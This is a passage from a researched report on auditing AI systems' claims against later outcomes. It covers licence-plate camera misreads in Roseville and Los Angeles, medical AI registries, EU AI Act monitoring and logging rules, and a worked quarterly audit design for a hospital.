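The adjudicator should decide what happened before seeing the system's answer. Otherwise, the audit partly measures how much that answer influences the adjudicator. For example, a doctor who knows that the system found no clot may read a faint shadow on a later scan as harmless. The audit software can prevent this by removing the system's conclusion from the file.

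The check also needs a named owner with money and staff time, preferably someone who didn't choose the system. Otherwise, staff will usually put it off each month to do more urgent work. Rao and colleagues also heard that organisations with too few AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

Finally, the organisation should decide in advance what action each error rate will lead to and who will take it. If people see the results before deciding, they can easily find a reason to wait for another month of data. One expert told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

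### Misread licence plates in Roseville

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and alert the police when a plate matches a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. The police department in Roseville, California, counted 1,011 misreads among 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024, or 71%. These figures come from Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026), which summarises records obtained by Business Insider.

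Licence plate alerts are among the easiest AI judgments to check, because each comes with a photograph that a dispatcher can compare with the listed plate within minutes. Officers must then confirm the plate on the car before stopping anyone. The department says that no misread led to a stop or an arrest.

Catching errors did not stop them from recurring. The software repeatedly misread a "9" as an "8" on one innocent driver's plate and matched it to a stolen car. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* quotes a dispatch supervisor on a known false match: "It's easier at this point we have it memorized". Supervisors complained to Flock, and one of its product managers replied that he was writing code to improve the system. Flock blames the errors on older hardware and on cameras that the city wanted mounted higher and farther from traffic than usual.

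Forrester, a consultancy, concludes that Roseville failed to enforce its verification rule, but the absence of wrongful stops suggests that the rule worked and that the failure came afterwards. The department's public account describes each step for verifying an alert but gives no error rate at which the department would suspend alerts or require new cameras. Every 60 days it audits user accounts, searches and plates that staff add to the list by hand. These audits can catch misuse by officers, but they don't measure how often the cameras are wrong.

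The 71% figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, so it could be true even if the cameras read 96% of all plates correctly. Forrester reports that Flock advertises 96% accuracy under optimal conditions, and presents the gap between the two numbers as a sign that the claim failed in practice. If cameras read a million plates, 30 of them on wanted cars, and get 96% right, they correctly flag about 29 wanted cars and misread about 40,000 plates. If 71 of those misread plates match an entry on the hot list, 71% of the alerts are wrong.

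The department's count also leaves out wanted cars that the cameras missed, since a missed car produces no alert. To estimate how many plates the cameras misread overall, staff could type in the plates from a few hundred randomly chosen photographs without seeing the software's readings, then compare the two. They would have to do this within 60 days, before Roseville deletes the data.

In Los Angeles, officers confirmed that 161 alerts in the two months under review matched the plate on the car, but later found that the vehicles had not been stolen. Such errors can arise when nobody removes a recovered car from the list of stolen vehicles. A claim record should therefore treat "this plate reads 8ABC123" and "this car is stolen" as separate claims, because errors in them need different remedies.

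404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the Los Angeles police let their Flock contract lapse, partly because of this finding. But the alerts in the review came from cameras made by Axon, a different company, and ending the Flock contract won't update a hot list. The lapse may help more with the inspector general's separate concern about who could see the data.

Outsiders can rarely make even this kind of comparison. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) found only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published errors from its plate readers. In a typical period there, police released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert. The institute has a stake in the issue because it is suing two cities over plate readers.

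### Why few organisations check routinely

Rao and colleagues based their March 2026 report on three workshops and 87 papers. The workshops drew about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten US agencies. The report records what these people consider difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

Many of them said they had no trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. Without agreed methods, two hospitals could check the same product and get results that nobody can compare.

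Incentives are also weak. A supplier gains little from building monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them, and a company that discloses errors can help its competitors or invite lawsuits. Internal rules can also delay the checks. One expert described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from full ethics review.

Different organisations hold the information needed for these checks. A developer knows how its model works but may not know how customers use it, while a hospital has the outcomes but can't inspect the model. Privacy law and customer contracts may stop them from exchanging records. Even the public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria.

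### Registries and public programmes

A registry can solve part of this problem by collecting results from many sites in the same format. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched one, Assess-AI, on November 18, 2024. It gathers the output of AI tools that read medical images, and details of the patient and the scan. Each site can compare its results with national figures for the same or similar products. The registry was still operating in August 2026, when the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* described it as continuously monitoring clinical AI. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) reports that the college has also published its first formal guidance on using and monitoring such tools, as well as the registry's technical framework.

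Axis Imaging News' *ACR Launches AI Quality Registry* explains that the registry mainly compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report. Radiologists already write reports for almost every scan, so the registry can quickly show whether a tool starts to behave differently after a software update. But the radiologist reads the same image at about the same time and may already have seen the AI's answer. If both miss a tumour, the registry records an agreement. Catching such errors would require later evidence, such as biopsies and interval cancers.

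The college also runs a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI. According to AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*, the scheme recognises organisations that attest to having suitable governance, testing and monitoring. Patients can learn from this recognition that a site has a monitoring process, but not how often its AI tools are wrong.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is trying to automate the search for later evidence. Its *PRECISE-AI* describes a five-part programme of the same name. One part is meant to extract the "ground truth" about each patient from clinical data. The others cover detecting and correcting models that get worse, communicating uncertainty to doctors, sharing data between institutions, and independently testing the results. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* sets a three-year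 budget period for the first two phases and requires teams to test each medical use at three clinical sites in the first phase. The call for proposals has closed.

The programme also aims to correct models without human oversight. This is risky when treatment affects outcomes, because retraining can hide harm, as in the radiotherapy example. A safer design would detect problems automatically but have a person find the cause before the model is corrected.

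ARPA-H justifies the programme by saying that no clinical AI model is regularly tested in use. That claim is probably out of date, because University of Utah's *Town Hall* (2024) used the same wording for an event a month before Assess-AI opened.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is at an earlier stage. On September 30, 2025, it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use and detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The agency said the request did not set out new guidance or expectations, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports.

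### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its main duties here do not apply yet. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on July 27, 2026. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. The law attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards.

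Once the duties apply, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The company must write a monitoring plan, but the article leaves it a good deal of freedom and does not mention random audits or matching claims to outcomes. Organisations using the system "may" provide data, but the article does not itself oblige them to. It also exempts sensitive operational data held by the police, so a supplier of plate readers could lack the records needed to find misreads.

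The Commission now has more time to explain what a good plan contains. The earlier text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required a binding template by February 2, 2026. The amended article replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and support monitoring. It lists what the logs must contain only for some systems that identify people from biometric data. Those logs must include, for example, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, a supplier's log could leave out the stated confidence, so it wouldn't necessarily serve as a claim record.

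Suppliers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. *Record Keeping*, from appliedAI Institute, describes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. None of the 11 amendments listed in the independent guide changes these rules, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the change to the template.

Six months is too short for many of the claims that most need checking.

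| Claim | When the answer arrives | Would a six-month log still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has no blood clot | About 90 days later | Yes |
| A client will reach a stated goal in a case due for trial | Six to 12 months later, or more if the court postpones it | Usually not |
| A mammogram shows no cancer | Up to the next screening, often two years later | Not if the cancer appears late |
| A convicted man committed the crime | More than ten years later, in Ronald Cotton's case | No |

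The law allows longer storage and requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A supplier whose claims take two years to resolve therefore has a good argument for keeping its logs that long, although data protection law can require earlier deletion. An organisation should set a storage period that covers the delay it expects plus time for adjudication, and be ready to justify it.

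### Privacy, lawsuits and cost

Keeping charts for years to check an AI system risks exposing thousands of patients in a leak. Deleting everything after 60 days, as Roseville does, protects drivers from long-term tracking but makes later checks impossible.

An organisation can reduce this conflict by choosing its audit sample at the time the system makes the claims. It keeps the full inputs for the sampled claims under tight access controls. It deletes the inputs for the other claims when the follow-up period ends, unless someone has complained, and keeps only the claim, confidence, date and model version. A hospital that does this loses most of the charts it could have used to test a new model on past cases, though a random tenth of them would often be enough.

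Fear of lawsuits may deter hospitals more than privacy concerns do. If a patient sues over a missed clot, a file showing that the hospital later judged the system wrong could help the patient's lawyer. Hospitals usually address this through *protected peer review*. Most US states limit how a hospital committee's discussions about the quality of care can be used in court. A 2005 federal law also protects certain analyses that hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations. Neither protection covers the original medical record.

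A claim record could fall on either side of that line. The system's answer, written during care, looks like part of the chart, while the adjudicator's later ruling looks more like peer review. A hospital should get legal advice and arrange to store the two separately before it records the first claim, because it can't easily create the protection afterwards.

Protecting error reviews from disclosure prevents patients and other hospitals from learning from the errors. A reasonable compromise is to protect discussions of individual cases but publish the total numbers of claims made, claims checked, errors found and patients not traced. An injured patient can still sue a hospital that keeps no records, and the hospital would then have no evidence that the system was usually right.

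Organisations can encourage people to report mistakes by protecting those who do, as US aviation does. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots and other aviation workers. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The reports have exposed many hazards. A hospital could use the same approach for complaints and near misses, alongside its random audit.

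The hospitals' main objection is cost. In its response to the FDA, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That focus is sensible, since a system that drafts appointment letters doesn't need 90-day follow-up. The expense of checking higher-risk devices depends mostly on sample size, and a hospital that makes 10,000 claims a month needs hardly more audits than one that makes 1,000. Small hospitals are at a disadvantage because they must draw nearly the same sample from far fewer patients. They could pool their results, provided they use the same model version and the same rules for errors.

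### A worked design for one hospital

Suppose a large hospital uses an AI system to rule out dangerous conditions in emergency patients. The system makes 1,000 claims a month with an average confidence of 98%, so about 20 should prove wrong. For each condition, the claim record lists the diagnoses that will make the claim count as an error if they are made within 90 days.

As the system makes each claim, the software gives it a one in ten chance of entering the audit. This selects about 100 claims a month, or 300 a quarter. Staff search linked hospital records and the death register, and a nurse phones each patient between day 84 and day 98. Two clinicians who can't see the system's answer then judge every case that may be an error, along with some cases where the patient stayed well.

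If each patient takes 20 minutes to trace, tracing takes about 33 hours a month. The two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on each of 20 charts, which adds 10 hours. The owner, such as the hospital's head of patient safety, therefore needs a budget for about 43 hours a month, roughly a quarter of a full-time job.

Before the system goes live, the hospital agrees on what each result will mean.

| Result for one quarter's 300 audited claims | Action |
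|---|---|
| 0 to 8 errors | Continue, and publish the count |
| 9 to 11 errors | Double the next quarter's audit and look for a common cause |
| 12 or more errors | Require a further test or a senior doctor's review before anyone relies on these claims |
| More than 15 patients untraced | Report a range instead of a single rate, and improve tracing before the next quarter |
| Any error that reveals a technical fault, such as another patient's blood test in the chart | Suspend the affected claims the same day |

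If a system's stated error rate of 2% is accurate, it would make about six errors in 300 claims. It would set off a false alarm, by reaching the trigger of 12 errors by chance, in about one quarterly audit in 50. If the true error rate were 6%, the audit would reach the trigger 95% of the time. A true rate of 4% would be detected only about half the time in a single quarter, and about 80% of the time over two quarters. Halving the audit to 150 claims, with a trigger of eight errors, would lower the chance of detecting a 4% rate in one quarter to about 25%.

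Untraced patients add to the uncertainty. With six known errors and 15 missing patients, the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

Staff also investigate every complaint, but a complaint affects the quarterly count only if the claim was already in the random sample. Otherwise, a news story that prompted more patients to complain could make the system look worse even though it had not changed.

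The delay remains the weakest part of the design. Follow-up for claims made from January to March ends in early July, and the last rulings come two weeks later. By then the system has made about 3,700 more claims. The hospital can shorten the wait by ruling on possible errors as soon as they appear. The number of confirmed errors in a quarter's sample can only rise, so acting as soon as the twelfth is confirmed does not add false alarms. If linked records revealed half of all errors within 30 days, a system with a 6% error rate would probably reach twelve confirmed errors in April.

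The supplier could also replace the model mid-quarter. The hospital's contract should require advance notice, so that staff can run a replay first and start a separate count for the new version.
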